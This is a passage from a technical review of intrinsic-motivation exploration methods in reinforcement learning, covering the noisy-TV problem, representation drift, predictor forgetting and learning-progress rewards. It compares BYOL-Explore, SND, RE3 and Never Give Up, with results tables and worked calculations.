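BYOL-Explore is a curiosity method whose target encoder slowly follows another encoder that is still learning. In a small maze, agents trained on intrinsic reward alone had to get past four moving blocks. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the second, while RND and a version of BYOL-Explore with hindsight added explored the whole maze. In another version of the maze, doing nothing filled the view with random pixels. BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly, while the hindsight agent did as well as it had without the noise.

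RND also suffered badly from the random pixels, even though its target is a fixed function of the observation. Each screen of static is a new image, so the predictor never has enough similar images to train on. RND can handle unpredictable transitions between familiar screens, as in Montezuma's Revenge, but not a source that keeps producing unfamiliar ones.

Hindsight may not stop false novelty from drift. Suppose an encoder update moves the features of a familiar outcome by Δ. Network g has learned to reconstruct the old features, so its error rises to about ‖Δ‖² until it has trained on the new ones. z could eventually encode a shift that is the same everywhere, because such a shift reveals nothing about the state or the action. But encoding a shift that differs between rooms would reveal the room, which the second term penalises. The proof doesn't cover drift, because it concerns a fixed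 solution and a moving encoder keeps changing the solution.

Experiments by Jarrett and colleagues suggest that randomness was a bigger problem than drift in one case. On Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately when trained on intrinsic reward alone. The hindsight version reached most of the rooms, although it still had a moving target encoder. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. If drift had stopped BYOL-Explore, adding hindsight should not have helped. However, the comparison has only three runs per method, and the losses added for hindsight may also have changed what the encoder learned and how fast it moved.

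### Paying for progress instead of error

Another way to deal with the noisy TV is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. The error on a random channel stays high but stops falling, so watching it eventually brings no reward. Burda and colleagues considered this idea in the RND paper but thought that existing versions needed too much computation to run at scale.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, present a cheaper version called Learning Progress Monitoring. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and ε is the logarithm of its mean squared error. A second network, the error model, learns from a short queue of recent errors to predict what ε was before the dynamics model's latest update. The reward is

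predicted old ε − current ε.

The reward is positive where the model has improved, near zero where it has not, and negative where it has become worse. The researchers use the predicted error as the baseline because a single old model's error can be misleadingly low by chance. They prove that their idealised reward is at least a constant times the information gained about the model's parameters and that, under an extra condition, it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound does not guarantee that a larger gain earns a larger reward.

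In a first test with images of handwritten digits, one transition always led from a zero to the same zero, and another led from a one to a random image of a digit from two to nine. The rewards for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. Another method, AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and temporarily favoured the random transition.

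The researchers then measured exploration in a 3D maze with 2,176 states. Their agent visited an average of 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when choosing to do nothing displayed a random photograph. Both were the best results in the comparison. Without noise, it visited about 1,269 states, judging by the figures they give, slightly fewer than the best rival's 1,276.

The results are more mixed in MountainCar, where a car must build momentum to climb a hill. The researchers removed the usual rewards and placed three reward points at random locations. In the noisy version, an extra control let the agent freeze the car and receive random numbers in place of its position and speed. The table shows how much of the state space each method covered, averaged over five runs.

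| Method | No noise | Noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced exploration the least for learning progress, but without noise it explored less than two of these other methods. Its lead over the ensemble under noise is also small compared with its own standard deviation of 14.6 points. Inverse-dynamics curiosity had the largest drop, which fits the Unity result, because in both cases the agent could switch on the noise itself.

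Hou and colleagues also tested their method on three Atari games, each with and without noise that the agent could trigger. It did best in four of the six comparisons, and its score on Space Invaders fell by only 3.9% when they added noise. On Montezuma's Revenge it began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

### Can learning progress pay for drift?

Hou and colleagues' dynamics model predicts the observation itself, so it has no learned target that could drift. Raw pixels are usually a poor target, but using the difference between two errors as the reward largely removes the part of the error that never improves. If a designer applies the same reward to learned features, the target can drift, and the effect on the reward depends on how the program measures the old error.

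In the earlier lag example, where the target moves steadily and the predictor closes a tenth of the gap at each step, the gap settles at 0.2 and the squared error at 0.04. If the program compares the errors it recorded at successive visits, it finds no improvement and gives no reward, whereas a plain prediction-error bonus would stay at 0.04.

Now suppose the program scores the old and new predictors against the same current features. The update reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.18 and the squared error from 0.04 to 0.0324, so the agent receives a reward of 0.0076 per visit for as long as the drift lasts. The new predictor predicts the current features better, but it has learned nothing new about the environment.

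Taking logarithms makes this worse. The reward becomes ln(0.04/0.0324), or about 0.21. Because it depends only on the ratio of the errors, it would be the same if the drift were ten times slower. With some leftover noise in the error, very slow drift would produce a smaller reward.

Hou and colleagues' error model learns from recorded errors, so it resembles the first arrangement more closely. If a sudden jump in the features raises the squared error on a familiar state from 0.001 to 0.09, the agent first receives a reward of about −4.5, then positive rewards adding up to the same amount as the predictor relearns the state. The rewards sum to zero if the error model keeps an accurate record. An implementation that replaced negative rewards with zero would leave only the positive ones, so the agent would gain from the jump. Predictor forgetting would have the same effect, since the agent could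 leave a room, let the predictor forget it, and return for the reward from relearning.

### Information gain and disagreement

A reward for information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the environment. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that this reward fades to zero as data accumulate, even when transitions are noisy. The proof assumes that the next state equals f(s,a) plus noise, with one true function f and one true noise level. The agent has less left to learn as its beliefs settle on that function and noise level.

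If s is a vector of learned features, an encoder update replaces f with a different function. The agent then has to learn how the new features behave, even though the environment hasn't changed, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Computing exact information gain takes a lot of computation, so designers often approximate it by training several dynamics models and rewarding the agent where their predictions disagree. At a noisy TV, all the models eventually predict the same average and the reward fades. This approach also helps under drift, because the target doesn't appear in the formula for the reward. If the models take raw observations and agree about a familiar state, they still agree immediately after the target moves, so they are all wrong by the same amount and the reward stays low. Some disagreement may appear while they retrain at different speeds. Models that take encoded observations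 are less protected from drift, because an encoder update gives them unfamiliar inputs. These claims about drift are deductions from the formula, and Hou and colleagues' comparison, which includes an ensemble, does not test them.

### When randomness is the best-paid choice

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that even a very good predictor, with stable features and a perfect memory, would not cure most of these problems. They study which policy is best under each intrinsic reward if the agent optimises that reward exactly, and leave aside whether any training algorithm would find that policy.

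Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes, inspection and play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then keeps the display off. Play keeps the display on, with a digit the agent selects and a colour that depends on a fair coin, but it reveals nothing about the alarm. The agent can observe the alarm itself in both modes.

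Inspecting is more informative than watching the display, because the agent already knows how the display works and can simulate the digits and colours it misses. An agent that skips inspection cannot learn from any finite silence whether the alarm will still ring. Viteri and colleagues measure this loss as the worst-case error in reproducing an inspection's result from the agent's experience. The error is (1 − s)/2 for an agent that inspects with probability s, so an agent that never inspects has an error of 1/2 and can do no better than guess.

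A reward for surprise nevertheless favours play. The reward is −log₂ q for an observation to which an ideal forecaster gave probability q, so a coin toss always gives one bit, however many came before it. The best policy under this reward never inspects, whatever the discount factor. The best policy under a count-based bonus also never inspects over any horizon of at least 64 steps, because play keeps producing varied observations while inspection leaves the display blank. Empowerment, which rewards the agent for the influence its actions have on later observations, leads to the same policy.

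An agent rewarded for discounted information gain chooses inspection. Without the discount, the reward favours neither mode. Every policy earns two bits in total, because an agent that waits eventually learns as much on average. In a second example, two other measures of changing beliefs fail differently. They give more reward for learning three facts one at a time than for learning the same three and a fourth at once, because several small changes of belief add up to more than one large change.

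The proofs involve no encoder or neural network, so the failures cannot come from drift or forgetting, and some rewards would still favor noise even if both were fixed. The proofs do not show how often a trained agent would end up seeking noise. They also leave open whether rewards based on learning progress fail in the same way. Viteri and colleagues also study compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its past experience and compares the old and new descriptions on the same history. They found one example where an optimal policy under this reward misses information, but it requires the description language to be chosen before the set of possible worlds. Whether this can happen when the compressor has access to that set remains open.

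### Tests that separate the three causes

Randomness, drift and forgetting can all give a familiar state a high bonus, but their effects differ when an experimenter holds part of the system fixed. The predictions below follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

The simplest test is to freeze the encoder partway through a run and keep training the predictor. It is best to start two copies from the same checkpoint, freeze the encoder in one, and train both predictors on the same recorded experience, since the agents would otherwise visit different places. Consider a familiar state that keeps appearing in that experience:

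- If drift caused the bonus, it should fall in the frozen copy. In the lag example, each update multiplies the squared error by 0.81, so ten updates reduce 0.04 to about 0.005.
- If randomness caused it, the bonus should level off well above zero in the frozen copy.
- If forgetting caused it, the bonus should fall in both copies, because the predictor is practising on the state again. For a state missing from the recorded experience, it could keep rising even with the encoder frozen.

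A second test uses a fixed set of old transitions, which the experimenter stores and scores at intervals without training on them. The experimenter should record the features and predictions as well as the bonus. If the representation drifts, the features of the stored observations change. If the predictor forgets, the features stay the same and the predictions change. If randomness is the only cause, both can stay the same while the bonus remains high. A single stored outcome can't reveal randomness, so the set should contain many outcomes of the same action in the same state. The spread of their features then estimates the noise term.

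A third test combines networks saved at different points in training. The experimenter saves the encoder and the predictor early on, when the agent already knows a state well, and again much later. This gives four encoder-predictor pairs, and the experimenter uses each one to compute the bonus for the same stored transitions.

| Cause | Old predictor, old encoder | Old predictor, new encoder | New predictor, old encoder | New predictor, new encoder |
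|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | High | High | High | High |
| Drift, predictor has not adapted | Low | High | Low | High |
| Drift, predictor has adapted | Low | High | High | Low |
| Forgetting | Low | Low | High | High |

The third row describes drift that does not harm the reward. The features have moved, so the mismatched pairs give large errors, but the predictor has kept up with them and the agent receives a low bonus. Measuring only how far the features moved would wrongly suggest that the drift had caused false novelty.

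If the predictor takes encoded observations, the old predictor should receive inputs from the old encoder even when its target comes from the new one, because it was not trained on the new encoder's outputs. If the system normalises images with running statistics, each target network also needs the statistics from the same point in training. Otherwise an early RND target would receive images on a different scale from the one used at the time, and the test would wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the predictor.

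Real runs often show a mixture of noise, drift and forgetting. If the error on the later pair is 0.3 and the noise estimate from repeated outcomes is 0.2, the remaining 0.1 comes from the gap between the prediction and the best possible one. That remainder can't be split into separate amounts for drift and forgetting, because their contributions to the gap add as vectors before squaring. If each contributes a shift of length 0.2, the resulting error is 0.16 when the shifts point in the same direction, 0.08 when they are at right angles, and zero when they cancel because the prediction and the target moved together.

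## Methods whose prediction target keeps learning

Self-supervised Network Distillation (SND) and BYOL-Explore both train their target network throughout a run, and both beat random network distillation (RND) on most of the tasks where researchers compared them. This suggests that a moving prediction target doesn't always cause false novelty serious enough to make an agent explore badly.

### Training the network that RND froze

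In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) kept RND's bonus, the squared distance between the predictor's output and the target's, but trained the target network on the agent's observations. They argued that a random target has three problems: its usefulness depends on how the designer initializes its weights, the bonus varies little between states because a random network gives similar screens nearly the same features, and the bonus vanishes as the predictor learns.

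A novelty bonus should vanish where the agent has already been, but it can also vanish in places the agent hasn't visited. If two corners of a room have almost the same features, a predictor that has learned one corner can also predict the other.

The version called SND-V trains the target on pairs of screens. Half the time, both members of the pair are altered copies of one screen, for example with random noise added to the pixels, and the desired squared distance τ between their features is 0. Otherwise the pair consists of two different screens and τ is 1. For features z and z′, the loss is

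(τ − ‖z − z′‖²)².

Suppose the target gives two copies of one screen the features (0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1). Their squared distance is 0.01, and the loss is 0.0001. Another screen has the features (0.5, 0.5). Its squared distance from the first copy is 0.25, so the loss for that pair is 0.56. Training pushes the features of the two screens apart until their squared distance is 1, even if the screens differ only in the position of one small figure.

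This loss depends only on the distances between features. It stays the same if all the features rotate together or shift by the same amount, so it doesn't prevent either kind of drift.

The other two versions train on consecutive screens. SND-STD learns to pick the next screen out of a batch, using features of the whole image and of its parts. In early tests its features grew exponentially until training broke down, an extreme case of representation drift. If a feature vector of length 1 doubles, a predictor that had matched it exactly now has a squared error of 1. The researchers fixed this by penalising large matching scores. SND-VIC pulls the features of consecutive screens together, keeps each feature's standard deviation across a batch from falling much below 1, and discourages features from duplicating one another.

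The researchers tested the methods on six Atari games and four games from Procgen, whose levels are computer-generated. For Procgen, they chose levels on which an ordinary agent had scored nothing. Agents received a reward of 1 for each increase in the game score, whatever its size. The table shows the average total reward per episode over about nine runs.

| Environment | RND | SND-V | SND-STD | SND-VIC |
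|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5.33 | 8.87 | 7.76 | 8.45 |
| Gravitar | 6.63 | 4.73 | 5.89 | 10.05 |
| Venture | 11.18 | 9.71 | 9.54 | 11.36 |
| Private Eye | 2.41 | 6.44 | 3.79 | 5.93 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solaris | 3.84 | 3.96 | 11.61 | 10.85 |
| Caveflyer | 0 | 7.28 | 10.86 | 11.14 |
| Coinrun | 0.25 | 9.40 | 9.40 | 2.55 |
| Jumper | 0.03 | 9.22 | 9.76 | 9.76 |
| Climber | 1.00 | 4.63 | 1.48 | 6.62 |

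SND-VIC scored higher than RND on every game except Pitfall!, where every method failed. Its lead on Venture is small enough to be chance. SND-V scored lower than RND on Gravitar and Venture. On Montezuma's Revenge, an SND agent completed the whole first level, which the researchers believed no agent with intrinsic motivation had done before.

### Finer distinctions or continued movement

Pecháč and colleagues attribute the better results to features that separate similar states. To check this, they collected 10,000 screens from the play of the best agent of each kind and examined the target's features. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average feature vector had a length of 1.9 for RND and between 4.9 and 6.4 for the trained targets. They also measured how much the features varied in each direction. The median was 24 for RND, 378 for SND-V and 8,429 for SND-VIC, so those two trained networks spread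 the screens over many more directions. SND-STD's median was only 26, but its features varied far more than RND's in their strongest directions.

A larger feature space did not reliably bring a better score. On Gravitar, SND-V's feature vectors were about ten times as long as RND's, but its best agent collected a reward of 9, compared with 20 for RND's best. The measurements also describe each network at a single moment, so the spread of its features doesn't show how quickly they are changing, if at all.

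In another, more relevant test, they recorded 2,700 states from a good agent's play on Montezuma's Revenge and trained each method only on the states up to a certain step. They then computed the bonus for those states and later ones. RND's bonus fell towards zero. The bonus from all three SND versions stayed much higher for unseen states than for past ones, and it peaked when a new room was coming up.

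This pattern could come from the target's movement as well as from finer distinctions. Movement may raise the bonus much less for past states than for future ones, because the predictor keeps training on past states and can follow their features as they change. It doesn't train on future states, so any correct predictions it had made about them go out of date. In the earlier lag example, the gap settles at 0.2 for a state the predictor trains on at every step, while the features of a state it doesn't train on move by 2 in a hundred steps.

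This kind of movement in the target could even help exploration, because it would stop the predictor from learning about new rooms in advance. But the predictor also gets no practice on a room the agent abandoned long ago, so that room's bonus would rise too.

Both explanations probably apply, but we cannot tell from the published tests how much each contributes. One way to find out would be to freeze the target network from the end of an SND run and use it to train a new agent and predictor. The new agent would have the benefit of the trained target's finer distinctions, but the target would not change during training. The only frozen target in the published comparison is a random network.

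### A target that follows the encoder slowly

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) trains the encoder and a model of the environment's dynamics with a single prediction loss, which is also the intrinsic reward. A recurrent network summarises the history. The dynamics model uses that summary and the actions that follow to predict the features of the next several observations, up to eight on Atari.

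The target features come from a second copy of the encoder. Gradient descent never touches this copy. Instead, after each training step, its weights θ̄ move slightly towards the weights θ of the encoder in training:

θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ, with α = 0.99.

If a weight is 0.50 in the target and 0.60 in the encoder, one update changes the target's weight to 0.99 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.501. If the encoder's weight then stays at 0.60, the difference between the two weights halves about every 69 updates.

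The loss for one guess is the squared distance between the guessed and actual features, after scaling both to length 1. This scaling prevents the runaway growth seen in SND-STD. The bonus for an observation is the sum of the losses for all the guesses the model made about it at earlier steps.

Averaging helps with some kinds of drift more than others. As a rough calculation, suppose the features move in proportion to the weights and the predictor closes a tenth of its gap at each step. Without averaging, if the encoder jumps by a distance of 1, the bonus starts at 1 and adds up to about 5.3 before the predictor catches up. With α = 0.99, the target covers the same distance gradually, so the bonus never exceeds about 0.006 and adds up to about 0.46.

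Averaging also smooths out random jitter, but it doesn't reduce steady drift in one direction, because after a few hundred updates the target moves as fast as the encoder while lagging behind it. The predictor's error then settles at the same level as without averaging.

Averaging also weakens the cancellation seen in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, where the prediction and the target move together. BYOL-Explore's predictor uses the current encoder's features, so a sudden update can shift the prediction immediately, while the target's weights move only a hundredth of the way towards the encoder's. The training loss counters such shifts by pulling the prediction back towards the target. Once the predictions are accurate, the loss also changes the encoder very little.

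In theory, a fast predictor also helps prevent feature collapse. An agent that learns by predicting its own features could minimize its prediction error by giving every observation the same features, which would bring every bonus to zero. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves for a simplified model that this collapse does not happen if the predictor learns faster than the encoder and no gradient flows through the target. Such a predictor would also reduce false novelty, though the proof doesn't address this.

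### Filtering out the small rewards

Guo and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation, subtract the running mean of the result, and replace negative values with zero. If the mean is 1.5, scaled bonuses of 0.5, 1 and 3 become rewards of 0, 0 and 1.5. This is meant to make the agent focus on the least predictable places first and the others later.

Like the subtraction in Yardımcı's robot experiments, this filter removes an increase in error that is the same everywhere, but not a burst of false novelty in one familiar room. Late in training, when drift may account for most of the remaining error, the mean is also low, so the largest of these errors would pass through the filter.

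The filter made little difference to the average results below. Scores are percentages, with random play at 0 and an average human player at 100, and each task's score is capped at 100. DM-HARD-8 consists of eight 3D tasks in which the agent must use objects in the right order to reach an apple. One agent learned all eight tasks from a first-person view, in rooms that changed every episode.

| Agent | Ten hard Atari games | DM-HARD-8 |
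|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6 | 69.9 |
| Without the filter | 92.7 | 65.5 |
| Predicting only one step ahead | 97.5 | 50.6 |
| Policy with its own encoder | 80.8 | not run |
| Frozen target | 6.8 | 19.9 |
| RND | 78.3 | 14.4 |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 57.4 | 12.4 |
| No bonus | 63.4 | 7.1 |

BYOL-Explore beat the human average on eight of the Atari games and four of the 3D tasks. With intrinsic reward alone, it explored more than 20 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 17 in the best published RND result. It probably could not have done this if false novelty had kept drawing it back to the early rooms. The scores in the table are the highest each agent reached at any point in training, averaged over three runs, so they would not show a later decline.

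### What freezing the target did

Setting α to 1 freezes the target at its random starting weights, which removes drift from the target. On Atari, the agent trained this way scored lower than the agent with no bonus in all ten games. On Alien, for example, it scored 412, while the agent with no bonus scored 18,253.

A frozen random target cannot fully explain the poor result, because RND also has one and averaged 78.3. BYOL-Explore's policy normally shares its encoder with the prediction model, so with a frozen target, the policy had to act on features trained partly to predict random features. This may have hurt the policy more than the bonus did. Guo and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so they did not test a frozen target with a separate policy encoder.

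On the 3D tasks, the agent with a frozen target got the maximum score of 10 on Navigate Cubes but almost nothing on Drawbridge, Throw Across and Baseball, where the full method scored 11.4, 8.5 and 9.9. The researchers suggest that the frozen target's random features encourage an agent to move around but not to handle objects. If so, the learned target did better because of the information in its features, and this benefit outweighed any harm from drift.

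A milder test is to change how fast the target moves. Guo and colleagues varied α, which sets this speed, on DM-HARD-8 and found the method fairly robust, with the best results at 0.99. *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested values from 0.99 to 0.9999 with a related method on three Atari games. The target takes about 69 updates to cover half the distance to the weights it tracks at 0.99, and about 6,900 at 0.9999. All the values generally gave more than twice the average score of the older methods.

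Gao and colleagues' bonus is less exposed to drift. It is the squared distance between the outputs of two networks that both learn to copy the slowly moving target. As with ensemble disagreement, the bonus for a well-learned state stays near zero when the target moves. When the researchers instead used one network and rewarded its distance from the target, the method had no clear advantage over the older ones. This result is consistent with target movement doing harm, but the benefit of using two networks may instead come from a better estimate of uncertainty.

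A steadier target cannot explain the gains that Jarrett and colleagues got by adding hindsight to BYOL-Explore, because they kept its averaging settings.

### A bonus that measures the encoder's own movement

One method directly rewards the agent for representation drift. In *Image Augmentation Based Momentum Memory Intrinsic Reward for Sparse Reward Visual Scenes*, Fang, Zhao and Liu (2022) compare the current encoder's features for an observation with those from a second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first's past weights. The bonus is the squared distance between the two sets of features. They reason that the two encoders produce similar features for familiar states and different features for new ones.

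In a 3D maze with a distant goal, their agent reached a 100% success rate at least seven times as fast as one with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. This fits the earlier suggestion that features often drift most in new places.

The method worked only with the right features. The policy shared the encoder, so the reward that trained the policy also changed the encoder. When the researchers computed the bonus from the encoder's output, the average bonus did not fall during training and at times rose. They explain that an agent can increase such a bonus by spreading its features apart without finding anything new. When they instead computed the bonus from the output of an additional small network that the policy's loss did not train, it fell gradually. This reduced the problem, but the policy could still affect its own bonus because the added network took its input from the shared encoder.

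### Averaged policy weights

*Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes its features from the policy network, which changes with every round of training. The bonus approximates E3B's elliptical formula, φᵀC⁻¹φ, but over the whole run instead of one episode. The features are gradients with respect to the policy's weights and can have more than a million entries, so the matrix C is far too large to invert.

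They therefore train 128 linear models to predict random numbers from the features. Suppose a state has a feature that no other state shares. After n visits to that state, a model's best prediction is the average of n random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the square of that average is 1/n on average. The bonus is the largest squared prediction among the 128 models, so it shrinks with visits without requiring a table of counts.

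The linear models keep what they learned from earlier features, so a rotation that would cancel out in E3B does not cancel out here. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent has seen 10,000 feature vectors of length 1, all in the same direction. A familiar state then has an elliptical value of about 0.0001. If an update rotates that state's features 30 degrees towards an unseen direction and C does not change, the value rises to 0.25, the same as for a state visited only three times.

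To limit drift in the features, Ash and colleagues compute them with a slow-moving copy of the policy. Each update moves the copy's weights a millionth of the way towards the current ones, so covering half the distance takes about 693,000 updates. If the program updates the copy once per round of policy training (every 16,384 steps), a run of 500 million steps includes about 30,500 updates. The starting weights would still make up 97% of the copy, so its features would be close to random. If the program updates the copy at every step, the copy follows the policy much more closely.

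The agents performed competitively with RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module on eight Atari games, but worse than RND on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers list the averaging among several tricks that seemed to help with changing features. They used the same averaging rate in every experiment they report, so its separate effect is unknown.

### Coordinates against a learned code

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, gave the same kinds of intrinsic reward to two agents in small grid worlds with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. One agent identifies its state by its coordinates and the direction it faces, which never change meaning. The other uses Dreamer, a system that learns a model of its world from images and represents each moment by a discrete code. For both agents, the novelty reward is

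−log(N(z)/N),

where N(z) is the number of visits to state or code z and N is the total number of visits. After 10,000 visits in total, a state seen 100 times earns 4.6 and a code seen once earns 9.2.

The Dreamer agent rewarded for novelty saw less varied observations and took less varied actions than the agents rewarded for information gain or for control over their surroundings. The researchers say that a few dimensions of its learned code kept changing, so the agent could collect novelty rewards without exploring. This is a more direct report of false novelty than any of the Atari studies gives.

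Drift may not be the only reason the same view gets different codes. Dreamer's code depends on the previous code and action as well as the current image, so the codes can differ even if training has stopped. Encoding the same stored sequences with an early and a late version of the network would separate the two effects.

The comparison between the agents is also loose, because they learn in different ways from different inputs, and in the main grid world one ran for 10,000 steps and the other for a million. Even the agent with fixed coordinates explored less thoroughly when rewarded for novelty than for information gain, so part of the weakness lies in the reward itself. In worlds without randomness, novelty still prepared the Dreamer agent well for later tasks in new layouts.

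A count table is also a harder case than a predictor, because practice on other states cannot restore a lost count.

### When a predictor can keep up

None of these studies reports the two quantities in the lag formula, which are the target's movement per step and the fraction of the gap that the predictor closes. SND used the same learning rate for its target and predictor, and the studies of averaging methods report how fast the target's weights move, but the same change in weights can change one room's features greatly and another's hardly at all. A setting such as α = 0.99 therefore does not guarantee that drift will be slow enough in a different game or network.

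How much the leftover gap matters depends on the size of the bonus for real novelty. A false bonus of 0.04 is harmless if new rooms give a bonus of 1, but serious if they give 0.05. The success of BYOL-Explore and SND suggests that new places usually gave clearly larger bonuses than the places their agents kept visiting. It is much weaker evidence about places the agents had left, where the predictor gets no direct practice. If the drift there is steady, slowing the target tenfold only means that the same false bonus takes ten times longer to build up while the agent is away.

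## Novelty measured as distance from remembered states

Some novelty bonuses store the features of earlier states and reward the agent when the current state's features are far from the stored ones. Prediction-error bonuses instead record past experience in the predictor's weights. A common distance measure is the distance to the k-th nearest vector in memory, so the bonus is small once the agent has seen k similar states. Memory-based methods have no predictor to retrain as the encoder changes, but their memory may contain features from an older version of the encoder.

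### Stale and fresh features

Suppose an encoder with two features gives a corridor the vector (1, 0), and the program stores that vector. Later training rotates all feature vectors by 60 degrees. The corridor's vector is now (0.5, 0.87), at a distance of 1 from the stored one, so the corridor appears new even though the program has already stored it. If the program had instead stored the observation and encoded it again with the current encoder, both vectors would be (0.5, 0.87) and the distance would be zero.

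Stale vectors can also make a new place look familiar. If the rotated encoder gives an unexplored room the vector (1, 0), that vector matches the old one stored for the corridor. If the corridor were re-encoded with the current encoder, the two places would be a distance of 1 apart.

This false novelty mostly disappears quickly if the agent keeps visiting the same state. With k = 3, three new visits put three up-to-date vectors in memory, so the agent gets almost no bonus on the fourth. Steady drift leaves a small permanent bonus. If the features shift by 0.02 in the same direction between visits, the third-nearest vector is always 0.06 away. But if the agent returns after fifty such shifts, the nearest remembered vector is 1 away.

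Re-encoding remembered observations with the current encoder removes the mismatch between encoder versions, but distances can still change as training continues. Observations seldom repeat exactly, so the bonus for a familiar place depends on the distance between the current observation and similar remembered ones, which further training may increase. Dividing by the average distance corrects for stretching that affects all states equally, but not for stretching limited to a single room.

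Some methods still recompute remembered vectors when the encoder changes, and others still leave them as stored. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes a comparison method that recomputes all 2,048 remembered vectors after every encoder update and divides the distance by a running mean. Another method keeps a queue of 2,048 vectors without recomputing them, although its encoder trains throughout the run. The method it adapts trained the encoder in a separate phase. The queue limits how stale the vectors become, because new entries push out the oldest.

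### RE3 and the frozen encoder

If the encoder never changes, a stored vector is always the same as a fresh one. Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, used this in a method called RE3. An encoder with fixed random weights turns each state into a vector y, which the program stores once, alongside the transition. The bonus is

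log(‖y − yₖ‖ + 1),

where yₖ is the k-th nearest stored vector, usually with k = 3. The formula comes from a statistical estimate of entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its visits widely.

Seo and colleagues argue that fixed features make the reward more stable, because the distance between any two states stays the same throughout training. The bonus still changes with the contents of the memory. It falls as the agent collects similar states and can rise when the program deletes old ones. In most of their robot-control tasks, the agent chose about 250,000 actions in a run of 500,000 steps, but the memory held only 100,000 transitions, so the first 150,000 were gone by the end. A place the agent had visited only in that early period could look new again, much as it could after predictor forgetting. The researchers also shrink the weight of the bonus during training, in most of these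 tasks to about 8% of its starting value after 250,000 updates, which would limit the effect.

To test the frozen encoder, they compared it with encoders that kept learning during the run, trained either on inverse dynamics or by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image. The agents used RAD, an algorithm that learns to control simulated robots from randomly cropped images. Over five runs per task, agents with the frozen encoder's random features needed less experience to learn than agents with either kind of learned features. In a separate test without task rewards, a one-legged robot also reached a wider range of body positions and speeds with random features.

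Seo and colleagues attribute the random encoder's advantage to stability, but one of their own results shows that stability can't be the whole explanation. A frozen network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had equally stable features but did worse than the random encoder. They suggest that photographs look too different from the simulated robots.

The way the program computed distances may also have put the learned encoders at a disadvantage. On the hopping task, the agent with inverse-dynamics features used about twice as much computation as the RE3 agent. Each update used a batch of 512 observations, so re-encoding all 100,000 stored observations at each update would have taken far more computation than that. The program therefore probably either used stale vectors or measured distances only within a batch, which would compare each state with far fewer others. The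 comparison would be fairer if RE3 and the learned encoders used memories of the same moderate size, with the learned encoders' vectors recomputed.

RE3 also outperformed prediction-error bonuses in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. It reached an average return of 0.49 after 2.4 million steps, compared with 0.20 for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. RND made no meaningful progress, even though it also uses a frozen random network. On a sparse-reward running task, RAD with RE3 scored 601.6, while RAD alone failed.

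### Emptying the memory after each episode

*Never Give Up* keeps a learned encoder but starts every episode with an empty memory. The encoder learns inverse dynamics, and the program adds each new feature vector to the memory as the agent plays. The episodic bonus is

1 / (√ΣK + c), with K = ε / (d²/dₘ² + ε).

Here d is the distance to one of the k nearest remembered vectors, the sum runs over those k neighbours, and dₘ² is a running average of such squared distances. The constants c and ε are both 0.001. K is therefore 1 for an identical vector and about 0.001 for one at a typical distance.

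With ten neighbours, a state that matches all of them gets a bonus of about 0.3, and a state at a typical distance from all of them gets about 10. If an encoder update moved a familiar state's features that far from its stored copies, the state's bonus would rise about thirtyfold. Smaller shifts would raise it less, and the program treats very small distances as zero.

Emptying the memory between episodes limits how much the encoder can change between the oldest vector and the newest. Each of the 256 parallel copies of the agent plays about 260 steps per second, while the central learner makes about five updates per second. An episode of 2,600 steps lasts about ten seconds, so at most about 50 updates separate its first and last vectors. A memory kept for a whole day would span more than 400,000 updates. The program also deletes the oldest entries if the memory fills up during a very long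 episode.

But old features can still affect training after the memory is gone. The agent computes the bonus while it plays and saves it with the experience, so the learner later trains on that number even if the current encoder would give a different one. The running average dₘ² could also lag behind the encoder if it carries over between episodes. When the features spread out, the average would stay too small for a while, and ordinary distances would look unusually large.

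Emptying the memory also doesn't keep the reward constant across episodes. As the encoder learns to distinguish two views of a room, the second view starts to earn a larger bonus, and the policy has to adjust. *Never Give Up* addresses unpredictable rewards in general by giving the policy its previous intrinsic reward and a memory of the current episode as inputs.

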